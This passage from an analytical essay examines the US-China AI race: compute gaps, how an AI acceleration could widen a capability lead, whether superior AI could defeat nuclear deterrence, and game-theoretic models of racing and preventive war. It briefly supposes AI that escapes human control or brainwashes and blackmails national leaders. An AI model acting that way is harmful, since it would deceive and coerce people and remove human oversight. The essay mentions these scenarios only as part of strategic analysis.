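All of these routes require computing power, the area where China is furthest behind. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

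In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They inferred its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Their estimate for the site is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

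Some parts of this gap would take much longer to close than others. Cottier and Bye assume that a chip takes four months to get from sale to operation. A company that already has the chips can build a data centre quickly. Elon Musk's xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Chip factories take much longer. The Taiwanese company TSMC took about three and a half years, from 2021 to late 2024, to get its first Arizona factory from the start of construction to mass production, even though it already knew how to make the chips and could buy the best machines. China can't buy the most advanced of those machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML shipped its first prototypes of them in 2006, but chipmakers began using the technology in mass production only around 2019.

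Meanwhile, the computing power a rival must match keeps growing. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing power doubles every nine months. At that rate, if a factory begun today takes as long to open as the one in Arizona, the world will by then be adding about 25 times as much per quarter as it does now.

Electricity is the exception. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power partly makes up for chips that do less work per watt, but not for a shortage of chips.

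China has got around the shortage partly by renting computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the amount China uses remotely at the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site. Renting is much faster than building, but the United States is now trying to cut off this access.

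The chip shortage also limits how widely Chinese companies can offer their own models. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A government that wanted to run millions of AI researchers or hackers would have the same problem on a larger scale.

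### Is a sufficient lead out of reach?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the ease of catching up to argue that racing to AGI isn't in any state's interest, including the likely winner's. They write that people who favour racing seem to imagine a level of AI that would dominate anything weaker, even the level just below it. If progress is more continuous, dominance might require being far ahead, for example at level 30 while the rival is at level 15. Copying and theft make such a lead hard to get, and a rival facing defeat could sabotage or attack the leader's programme. They say these arguments are not conclusive.

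They summarise their case as a game between two states. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice, and the arrows show how their arguments change those numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |

Under the initial payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. They then lower the payoff when both race, because racing makes catastrophes more likely, and the payoff for racing alone, because even the winner may not get a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still weakly dominant. Racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a state unsure of its rival would still race. The rest of their case therefore depends on their arguments that racing makes the rival more likely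 to race, and that deterrence and agreements can make the rival less likely to.

A sudden acceleration in AI progress is harder for them to answer. They accept that AI might rapidly build better AI and open up a large gap. Their main reply is that humans would then be more likely to lose control of the technology, in which case no state would have a decisive advantage. That risk is a good reason for the leader to fear winning, but it doesn't help the follower catch up.

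Most of the routes described above would also work less well. If the leader kept its new models private, the follower would have nothing to distill and little to read. Theft would still work, but the stolen copy would go out of date much faster. If the leader were progressing five times as fast as before, a one-month-old copy would be as far behind as a five-month-old copy would have been at the old pace. A stolen model good enough to do AI research could speed up the thief's own work, but the thief would need enough chips to run many copies of it.

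### How a three-month lag can become an eighteenfold gap

As METR found, the length of task that AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. If the follower is three months behind and both sides improve at this rate, the leader's AI can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long:

2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8

Now suppose that the leader alone speeds up fivefold for three months and then returns to the old pace. Those three months bring 15 months of ordinary progress:

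2^(15/3.6) ≈ 18

The assumed fivefold acceleration is deliberately large, since METR found that Anthropic was progressing only about twice as fast as before. The table starts with the leader at 27 hours, about the limit of today's best public models. One follower gets the same acceleration three months after the leader, and the other never gets it.

| Month | Leader | Follower that speeds up later | Follower that never speeds up |
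|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| 3 | 485 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 | 864 hours | 485 hours | 48 hours |

At month three, both followers can do what the leader could do three months earlier, so the lag by Raschka's method is still three months. But the gap in capability has grown from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 18. The leader's AI can now do a job that would take a skilled person twelve working weeks, while the followers' AI can do one that would take three or four days.

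The gap then depends on whether the follower can speed up too. If it can, the gap returns to 1.8 by month six. Otherwise, the follower will need 15 months to reach the level the leader had at month three. At month three, a lag calculated by looking back is the same in both cases.

Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general capability when its weights came out, by Raschka's measure. Yet it scored 32.2% in a British and American evaluation of hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3's successor, an October model, matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated attacks. AISI concluded that open-weight models had become better at hacking, while the gap in months had broadly held.

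Political decisions can easily take longer than three months. The House Homeland Security Committee recalls that another congressional committee warned about Huawei's network equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it for years before Congress paid to remove it. If a follower's government noticed the acceleration at month three and took six months to approve a crash programme, it would start at month nine, still 18 times behind, and then have to wait for chips.

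Slow political decisions would hurt the leader as well. If the follower can copy the acceleration three months later, the leader is more than ten times ahead for only six or seven weeks. A government that spent those weeks debating how to use its advantage would lose most of it. Both governments therefore have a reason to settle their plans before they know whether an acceleration is coming.

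## Could superior AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Those six or seven weeks in which the leader's AI is more than ten times ahead would be of little use against a follower with nuclear weapons, unless the leader could stop those weapons from reaching its cities or get its way without fighting. China has about 600 warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike*, an essay on the website LessWrong.

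A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Attacking such a state first is suicidal, even for a country with many more warheads. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

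In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to take this capability away:

1. Find and destroy all the weapons before anyone can launch them, which strategists call a "splendid first strike".
2. Shoot down whatever the victim launches in return.
3. Disrupt command and control, the network through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response.

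All three are extremely hard today. Radar barely works under water, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A missile defence has less than half an hour to stop warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground.

### The case that AI could do it

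Well before the current AI boom, some scholars thought nuclear forces were becoming easier to destroy. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) attributed this to more accurate weapons, which make hardened silos less safe, and better remote sensing, which makes forces harder to hide. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argued that command networks had become especially vulnerable.

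In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner goes much further and describes how superintelligence might destroy a rival's nuclear forces without significant casualties. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He doesn't estimate how reliable any of this would be.

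*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a more cautious version of the argument, which separates two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most other ways, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer face that threat. The paper says AI might produce a strategic monopoly by making the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could be found, by locating mobile launchers or by perfecting missile defence. Only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's standard of world domination.

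OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) gives the most concrete example of how fast this might happen. It supposes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast as it otherwise would. By 2040, sensing would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States would still be waiting to deploy the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines, and the technology for finding them would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that last submarine's life.

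Pruet and colleagues assume the factor of ten and don't claim to know whether AI will have that effect. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of chemistry into 25, but also two researchers who think AI could slow science down by making wrong theories more useful. None of the senior security officials and experts they interviewed was confident they could predict the outcome.

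Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes an economic argument instead. He thinks disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, mostly by automating engineering and paperwork. But his example uses a $100,000 interceptor, which would be a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor to $1 million, the price of the missile, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

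### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon wrote the fullest reply, in RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race. He argues that to cancel the effects of nuclear weapons, AI would have to enable either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects neither.

His first reason is complexity. The attacker has to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Even if AI analysed the sensor data brilliantly, the attack would still depend on thousands of pieces of equipment and people working as planned. The attacker also couldn't rehearse it realistically, because nobody can practise on another country's hidden submarines. An air traffic system, by contrast, improves because its operators see what goes wrong every day. AI could simulate the attack, but it would be very hard to know whether the simulations were right.

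Winter-Levy makes the same point about cyberattacks. Testing malware on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to practise on a model of a network it only partly knows. Fearon adds that cyber conflict makes any complicated operation less certain, because the attacker can't rule out that someone has broken into its own systems.

The defender, meanwhile, can make the problem harder:

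- It can build decoys, so that the attacker has more to find and is less sure of what it has found.
- It can randomise. If a general decides between plans by flipping a coin in private, no AI can know the plan before the general does.
- It can isolate its command systems from outside networks, a practice called air-gapping, and protect the remaining radio links with codes on paper.
- It can use other delivery routes. A perfect shield against missiles would not stop a smuggled bomb, and Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

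Fearon repeats a suggestion that the great powers could keep missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow. Most of these measures don't require advanced AI, so a country could adopt them while it was still behind in AI.

The one exception he admits is AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He isn't sure what anyone could do about that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

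The argument is weakest where Fearon relies on his fellow nuclear analyst Edward Geist, who argues from theoretical computer science that combining so much sensor data may take more computing time than any machine could supply. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a favourable review of Geist's book, points out that the mathematical result applies only to the worst possible cases, and that computers can often find a nearly optimal answer much faster. Such an answer might be good enough for an ordinary battle, but a nearly complete list of the enemy's submarines is not much use to an attacker that must find every one.

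### Why 99% is not enough

Suppose the follower has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. Suppose also that each success or failure is independent of the others. On average, 200 × 0.01 = 2 warheads survive. The chance that none survives is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. The table shows how this changes with a larger arsenal or a more reliable attack.

| Warheads | Chance of destroying each | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
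|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 600 | 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 600 | 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |

To be 99% sure of destroying all 200, the attacker could afford only about one failure in 20,000 attempts.

Missile defence greatly improves the attacker's odds. If the attacker destroys 99% of the warheads and then intercepts 90% of the rest, the chance that none gets through rises from 13% to 82%. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* therefore takes a combined attack more seriously than either method alone, as does Pimpale. A leader could come much closer to disarming its rival with two good systems than with one excellent system. But an 18% chance of losing at least one city is still a terrible risk, and the rival can raise that chance by adding warheads or decoys.

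How many surviving weapons an attacker would accept is a political question. Winter-Levy explains that most academics who study deterrence think an attack that misses a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal is little better than one that misses more, because the retaliation would be devastating either way. American policy, however, has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that believed this might take more risks in a crisis once AI had improved its odds, even if it never planned to attack first.

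### When failures are not independent

The 13% figure depends heavily on the unrealistic assumption that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If the follower kept its whole arsenal of 200 on one submarine and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying it, the average number of surviving warheads would still be two, but the chance that none survived would be 99% instead of 13%.

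The best answer to Fearon's point about complexity is what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many parts at once. An attacker doesn't need thousands of separate successes if it can find one weakness that the whole arsenal shares. Ukraine did something like this in June 2025, when, according to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, its agents hid drones in trucks near Russian air bases as far away as the Chinese border and launched them remotely. By Ukraine's count, they destroyed at least ten heavy bombers and damaged 41 planes in all. The bombers at these distant bases were all vulnerable to the same surprise, but the drones did not hit Russia's missile submarines or land-based missiles.

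The most worrying shared weakness is the command network. Let q be the chance that a single cyberattack silences every weapon. If it fails, the attacker falls back on destroying each of the 200 warheads with 99% reliability. The chance of no retaliation is then

q + (1 − q) × 0.13

With q at one half, this comes to about 57%, far better for the attacker than 13%. But to be 99% sure, the attacker would need q to be nearly 99% too, and states work hard to prevent that. They use several networks with different software, and some prepare to retaliate without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if the leadership stopped responding, although experts disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed (Horowitz 2026, *Artificial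 Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*).

The attacker can suffer a common-cause failure too. Suppose its plan has a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would save every warhead, such as a type of decoy that fools all its sensors. The average number of surviving warheads then rises from 2 to about 12. The chance of complete success can't exceed 95%, however reliable the attack is otherwise, and without a realistic test the attacker has no good way to rule out the flaw.

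So Fearon's conclusion still holds, but it depends more on testing than on complexity. AI might make each of the thousands of steps very reliable, but it would be much harder to convince a president that they don't all rest on the same mistake. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people overestimate how well it works, and a leader with a new, untested way of finding submarines would be in one.

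### A century of research in ten years

Fearon's case also depends on the defender having time to respond. He accepts that AI could make a disarming strike more likely to succeed against today's forces, but expects the threatened state to restore its deterrent. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI turns into a military advantage faster than the follower can adapt. If it does, the follower will be vulnerable for periods, as Soviet submarines were for part of the Cold War.

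Militaries adapt their large weapons very slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If research went ten times as fast as before, those eleven years would bring 110 years' worth of progress. A navy that waited for its next class of submarine would adapt far too late.

But the attacker has to build things as well. Filling the oceans with sensors or space with interceptors takes factories, launches and years of work, even if AI finishes the designs in a week. Some of the defender's best countermeasures are much quicker, such as stretching netting over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster. If both sides are limited mainly by how fast they can build, a century of research gives the attacker much less than a century's advantage.

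The exception is an advance that needs no new equipment. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. If AI became able to find mobile launchers in that data, the United States could gain an advantage almost overnight, and the follower might not know that it needed to respond. This seems the most plausible way for a short lead in AI to threaten a deterrent, and Fearon says little about it. Such an advance would threaten launchers more than submarines, which leave far less trace in the data.

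A lead of a few months therefore looks much too short to disarm a country like China or Russia. A lead of several years, combined with the explosive industrial growth that Davidson describes, would be far more dangerous. Decoys and dispersal might still protect a nuclear arsenal, but the record of the last eighty years can't show that they would, because no nuclear power has ever faced a rival that was decades ahead.

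Some of the fastest countermeasures are also the most dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect threatened states to consider letting more people order a launch, or building systems that retaliate automatically. Either would make an accidental war more likely. Horowitz thinks states will take such risks with AI mainly when they have lost confidence in their second strike. They could lose that confidence because they believe the leader has a capability that it doesn't have.

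### Could wealth do the job instead?

Even if the leader became far richer than a rival it couldn't disarm, it might not be able to make that rival obey. In about half of the runs of Sytsma's model, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. The United States and South Korea have a larger combined economic advantage over North Korea, which Winter-Levy puts at about a thousand to one, but they have had little success in making Pyongyang do anything it strongly opposes.

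Fearon explains this by comparing conflicts without nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poor country fighting for its survival can outbid a rich one that only wants a concession.

The auction also shows where wealth would help. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are high enough, which is why American nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine. A leader with much better conventional forces could win wars in third countries and take disputed territory, as long as it did not threaten anything its rival would risk a nuclear war to protect. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* suggests that the leader could continue in small steps, none of them worth a nuclear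 war, until the rival had lost most of its power. But the essay admits that nobody knows in advance which step would provoke a nuclear response.

The essay also cites the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly because of the cost of competing with a richer America. But that competition lasted more than forty years, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal still existed after the state collapsed. The example is better evidence that a richer country can slowly exhaust a rival than that it can command one.

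A very rich leader could also try to escape the deterrent by paying for missile defence, a possibility Fearon seems to underrate. At Pimpale's original prices, countering each dollar of missiles takes ten dollars of defence. If the leader were a hundred times richer than the follower, and the follower spent 1% of its income on missiles, the leader could counter them with 0.1% of its own. But the real ratio may be much worse for the defender. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defence that would cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years, and that it might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

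## Why do states respond to a leader by arming, allying or attacking?

Most theories of international politics predict that a follower with a working nuclear deterrent won't rely on it for safety while the leader pulls ahead, because the follower can't be sure how long the deterrent will last or what the leader will demand in the meantime.

### Power, threat and fear

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz started from the fact that no world government protects one state from another. A state that wants to survive has to look after itself, so it tries to offset the power of whichever state is strongest. Waltz expected weaker states to join the weaker side when they had a choice, because the strongest state is the one most able to hurt them. He also expected competitors to copy the military innovations of the most capable state, which comes close to predicting counter-racing.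 But he described only a tendency, so his theory doesn't predict when a particular state will respond, or whether it will arm or look for allies.

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. After 1945 the United States was much stronger than the Soviet Union, yet Western Europe and Japan sided with the Americans. How threatening a state seems depends on its total resources, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions look. By this reasoning, Japan might welcome an American lead in AI that alarmed China. What the leading state's politicians and executives say also matters. When Amodei writes of an "eternal 1991", China has more reason to feel threatened, even if American models have not improved.

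A leader with purely defensive aims can still provoke a response, because the steps a state takes to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe. Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that this dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Almost any step a state takes to make itself safer then threatens its neighbours. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. An AI system that finds security holes in American software so that engineers can fix them can also find holes in Chinese software, and China can't tell from outside which it is doing.

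### When a lead is too large to balance

In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued instead that balancing restrains a strong state only up to a threshold of power, and that the United States had passed it after the Cold War. Rivals would have had to spend enormous sums to catch up, or hold together a coalition in which every member wanted the others to pay. A state that armed heavily enough to worry the United States would have frightened its neighbours first. The historical evidence for this argument is disputed.

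If resistance becomes futile once the leader's advantage passes some threshold, the follower has to act before then. The most dangerous period may therefore be when the leader is approaching dominance. The United States largely skipped that period because it became dominant when its main rival collapsed. An AI leader would have to go through it while its rival could still resist. The period might also be long, since a follower that can destroy the leader's cities can still resist, however poor it becomes.

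### Attacking while there is still a chance

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight. War is so destructive that both sides would do better to agree on roughly the division they expect from fighting. He found two main explanations. The first is that states know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have reasons to mislead them. The second is the commitment problem, in which a state that is about to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand more.

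In Fearon's model of the commitment problem, two states divide a prize in every round. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on.

Suppose the follower has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.1 chance from the next round onwards. Today's prize is worth 1, and the follower values all future prizes together at 4, so 5 is at stake. If war costs it 0.1, attacking now pays

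0.5 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.4

The best the leader can do to keep the peace is to give up the whole of today's prize. From the next round, it will leave the follower only as much as the follower could get by fighting, which is (0.1 × 5 − 0.1) / 5 = 0.08 a round. Peace therefore pays at most

1 + 4 × 0.08 ≈ 1.3

The follower attacks because nothing would make the leader keep a promise to give it a larger share later, even though both states would be better off if such a promise could be relied on.

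If war costs 2 instead, attacking pays only 0.5. Peace can pay 1, so the follower prefers it.

| Cost of war | Attacking now pays | Peace pays at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last row's peace, the follower gets something today and nothing after that, and it accepts this because a later war would be even worse. Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears this kind of peace, even if it doesn't expect the rising state to attack it.

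The break-even level of losses is 1.5, or 30% of everything at stake. Losses from a nuclear war would be far higher, while those from a strike on a few data centres might be far lower if the strike stayed limited.

Both states in the example know the odds and each other's motives, so better intelligence wouldn't solve the problem. A leader could solve it by giving up part of its future strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which made preventive war less attractive.

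How fast power shifts is as important as how far. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that if states care enough about the future, they will fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the change in the chance of winning from one round to the next and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If the follower's chance falls by 0.4 in one round, this condition holds whenever war would destroy less than about 29% of the prize. If the same fall takes eight equal steps, the condition holds only when war would destroy less than about 5%. A slow shift lets the two sides adjust their terms as they go. An intelligence explosion would be close to the worst case, because most of the shift could happen before diplomats had finished one set of talks.

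The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of war before any state gets superintelligence. Fearon was more cautious about how much the commitment problem explains by itself. In 1914, fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The models also imply that the rising state should want peace while it grows, but *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were rising before the Second World War and chose to fight.

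### How the option of racing changes the choice

In the example, the follower can only fight or give in. If it could also race, and a crash programme would keep its future chance of winning close to today's, it could expect better terms later and would have less reason to attack. A leader that wanted to avoid war might therefore prefer a rival that thought it could catch up.

This works only while racing looks worthwhile. A follower that can't get enough chips may decide that a race would just delay its defeat. It may also learn that its programme has failed only in the next round, when its chance of winning a war is already 0.1. Racing also costs money every year, and Powell describes a separate route to war in which a state decides that fighting now is cheaper than paying for deterrence indefinitely. If the follower races too successfully, the leader expects to decline instead and has the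 same motive to attack.

### RAND's race games

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave out attacks and ask when two countries would speed up. In their model, published by RAND, each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. At the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay c, the cost of the extra danger. A country gains by accelerating alone if

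(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For illustration, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25. The left side is then 2, and a country's expected payoffs are:

| Its own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, so both accelerate and get 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. When c is 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 3 by accelerating and only 1 by holding back.

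This second problem remains however large c is. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries suffer c, so holding back doesn't avoid it. This follows from the model's assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If each accelerating country added its own loss of 3, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and assumes that waiting never lowers the chance of catastrophe. Under that assumption, the risk of catastrophe gives a state no reason to wait, however severe the catastrophe would be. The models differ on what fear of catastrophe can achieve largely because they make different assumptions about whether one state's restraint makes anyone safer.

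Abraham and colleagues also let the game last for many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Each gets C per round if both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone gets F. If the countries choose a pace and stick to it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With the numbers above and c at 1, restraint requires C to be at least about 0.11 higher than F when p = 0.9, which means AGI is ten rounds away on average. When p = 0.5, AGI is two rounds away on average, and C has to be at least 1 higher. Restraint that suits both countries while AGI is distant could therefore break down as it gets close.

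If the countries can change pace in response to each other, a threat can help keep both from racing. Both hold back, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. This can work if AGI is probably far off and ordinary AI brings greater benefits under mutual restraint than in a race. Each country must also notice when the other accelerates.

A second RAND model, in Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play can therefore undermine restraint here, although it can support restraint in the first RAND model. Root finds conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI only when he includes the cumulative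 dangers of misuse, loss of control and proliferation. In both models, fear of the technology encourages restraint more than fear of the rival does.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main assumptions of those who advocate racing. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are rational and know this. A state that is behind would then have good reason to take enormous risks to avoid losing the race, since losing would leave it at the leader's mercy. The more decisive the advantage, the more it should be willing to risk to stop the leader. It might attack data centres or chip factories and gamble that the war would stay limited.

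Katzke and Futerman consider how a leader might avoid provoking a rival. It could keep its programme secret, but they doubt that anyone could hide a project that needs so many chips and so much electricity. It could let the rival believe the race is still winnable, but then the race would have to be close, and the leader couldn't slow down for safety without risking its lead. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a two-year lead that gives the United States time to be careful also gives China a reason to attack. Better security has a similar drawback, since a rival that can't steal the leader's models has one less alternative to attacking.

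An AI race might lead to a war over something other than AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They give mutual restraint a payoff of 10 and a mutual race 1. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the one that races, which contradicts their text and is presumably a misprint. If those two numbers are swapped, a state should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This would support their claim that inspections don't have to be anywhere near perfect.

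The numbers make restraint look too easy because they treat falling under a rival's control as only slightly worse than a mutual race (0 against 1), although Katzke and Futerman describe it as a worst-case outcome. If its payoff were −50, a state would have to be about 86% sure that its rival would also hold back. In another of their examples, which is closer to this case, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, so it goes ahead. Holding back would be safer only if it put the chance of China building one below 10%. Adding the danger of war would make restraint more attractive, but they don't estimate how likely that war is.

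### Does the rival have to believe in superintelligence?

A rival that saw AI mainly as a way to make factories more productive would have no reason to bomb a data centre. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers it an open question whether, and how far, China is pursuing AGI rather than useful but less capable systems. Fearon concludes in the RAND collection that a decisive first-mover advantage is too unlikely to justify intensive racing or pre-emptive attacks, so a government that agreed with him would also have little reason to attack.

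But a rival doesn't need to be certain that it will weaken before it attacks. In the example, suppose the follower thinks the leader's AI might either cut the follower's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1 or leave it unchanged, and that both sides will find out in the next round. If war costs 0.1, the follower should attack once it thinks a fall is more than about 33% likely, even if the leader offers it the whole of today's prize. If war costs 1, the threshold rises to about 58%. At a cost of 1.5 or more, the follower shouldn't attack even if it is certain of a fall.

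The rival may also fear outcomes other than the one the leader hopes for. It might expect superintelligence to escape everyone's control, or fear that an overconfident leader would attempt a disarming strike and fail. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, whether or not they are right. A leader that thought it was only building better software could therefore unintentionally provoke an attack.

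Katzke and Futerman argue that if rivals didn't understand the importance of superintelligence, the United States would have no reason to race. That is true of a state that races only out of fear of losing. A state that wants the advantage for itself might see an unaware rival as an opportunity, since the rival wouldn't respond until it understood what was at stake. But keeping the rival unaware would be hard. To persuade Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for AI, advocates have to explain in public why winning would be decisive, and Chinese officials can read that explanation too.

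## What happened after HMS Dreadnought and the first atomic bomb?

Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, the most powerful battleship afloat, in December 1906, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Their main rivals, Germany and the Soviet Union, had nothing to match these weapons, but both had the scientists and industry to respond. The two cases are therefore a better test than the Gulf War of how a capable follower behaves. The questions for each are what the leader gained from its lead, what the rival could see, how fast it responded, and whether the lead caused the response or only hastened it.

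### A battleship built in fourteen months

A typical battleship of the time had four 12-inch guns, various smaller guns, and piston engines that drove it at 15 to 18 knots. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side, and turbines that could keep it at almost 21 knots, according to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016). It could catch or escape from older battleships and fire twice as many heavy shells at them.

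Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* dates the start of *Dreadnought*'s construction to October 1905, which gives a building time of 14 months. The encyclopedia's date of February 1906 is the launch date. The dockyard saved time by taking guns and turrets meant for other ships, and the next British battleships took more than two years to build.

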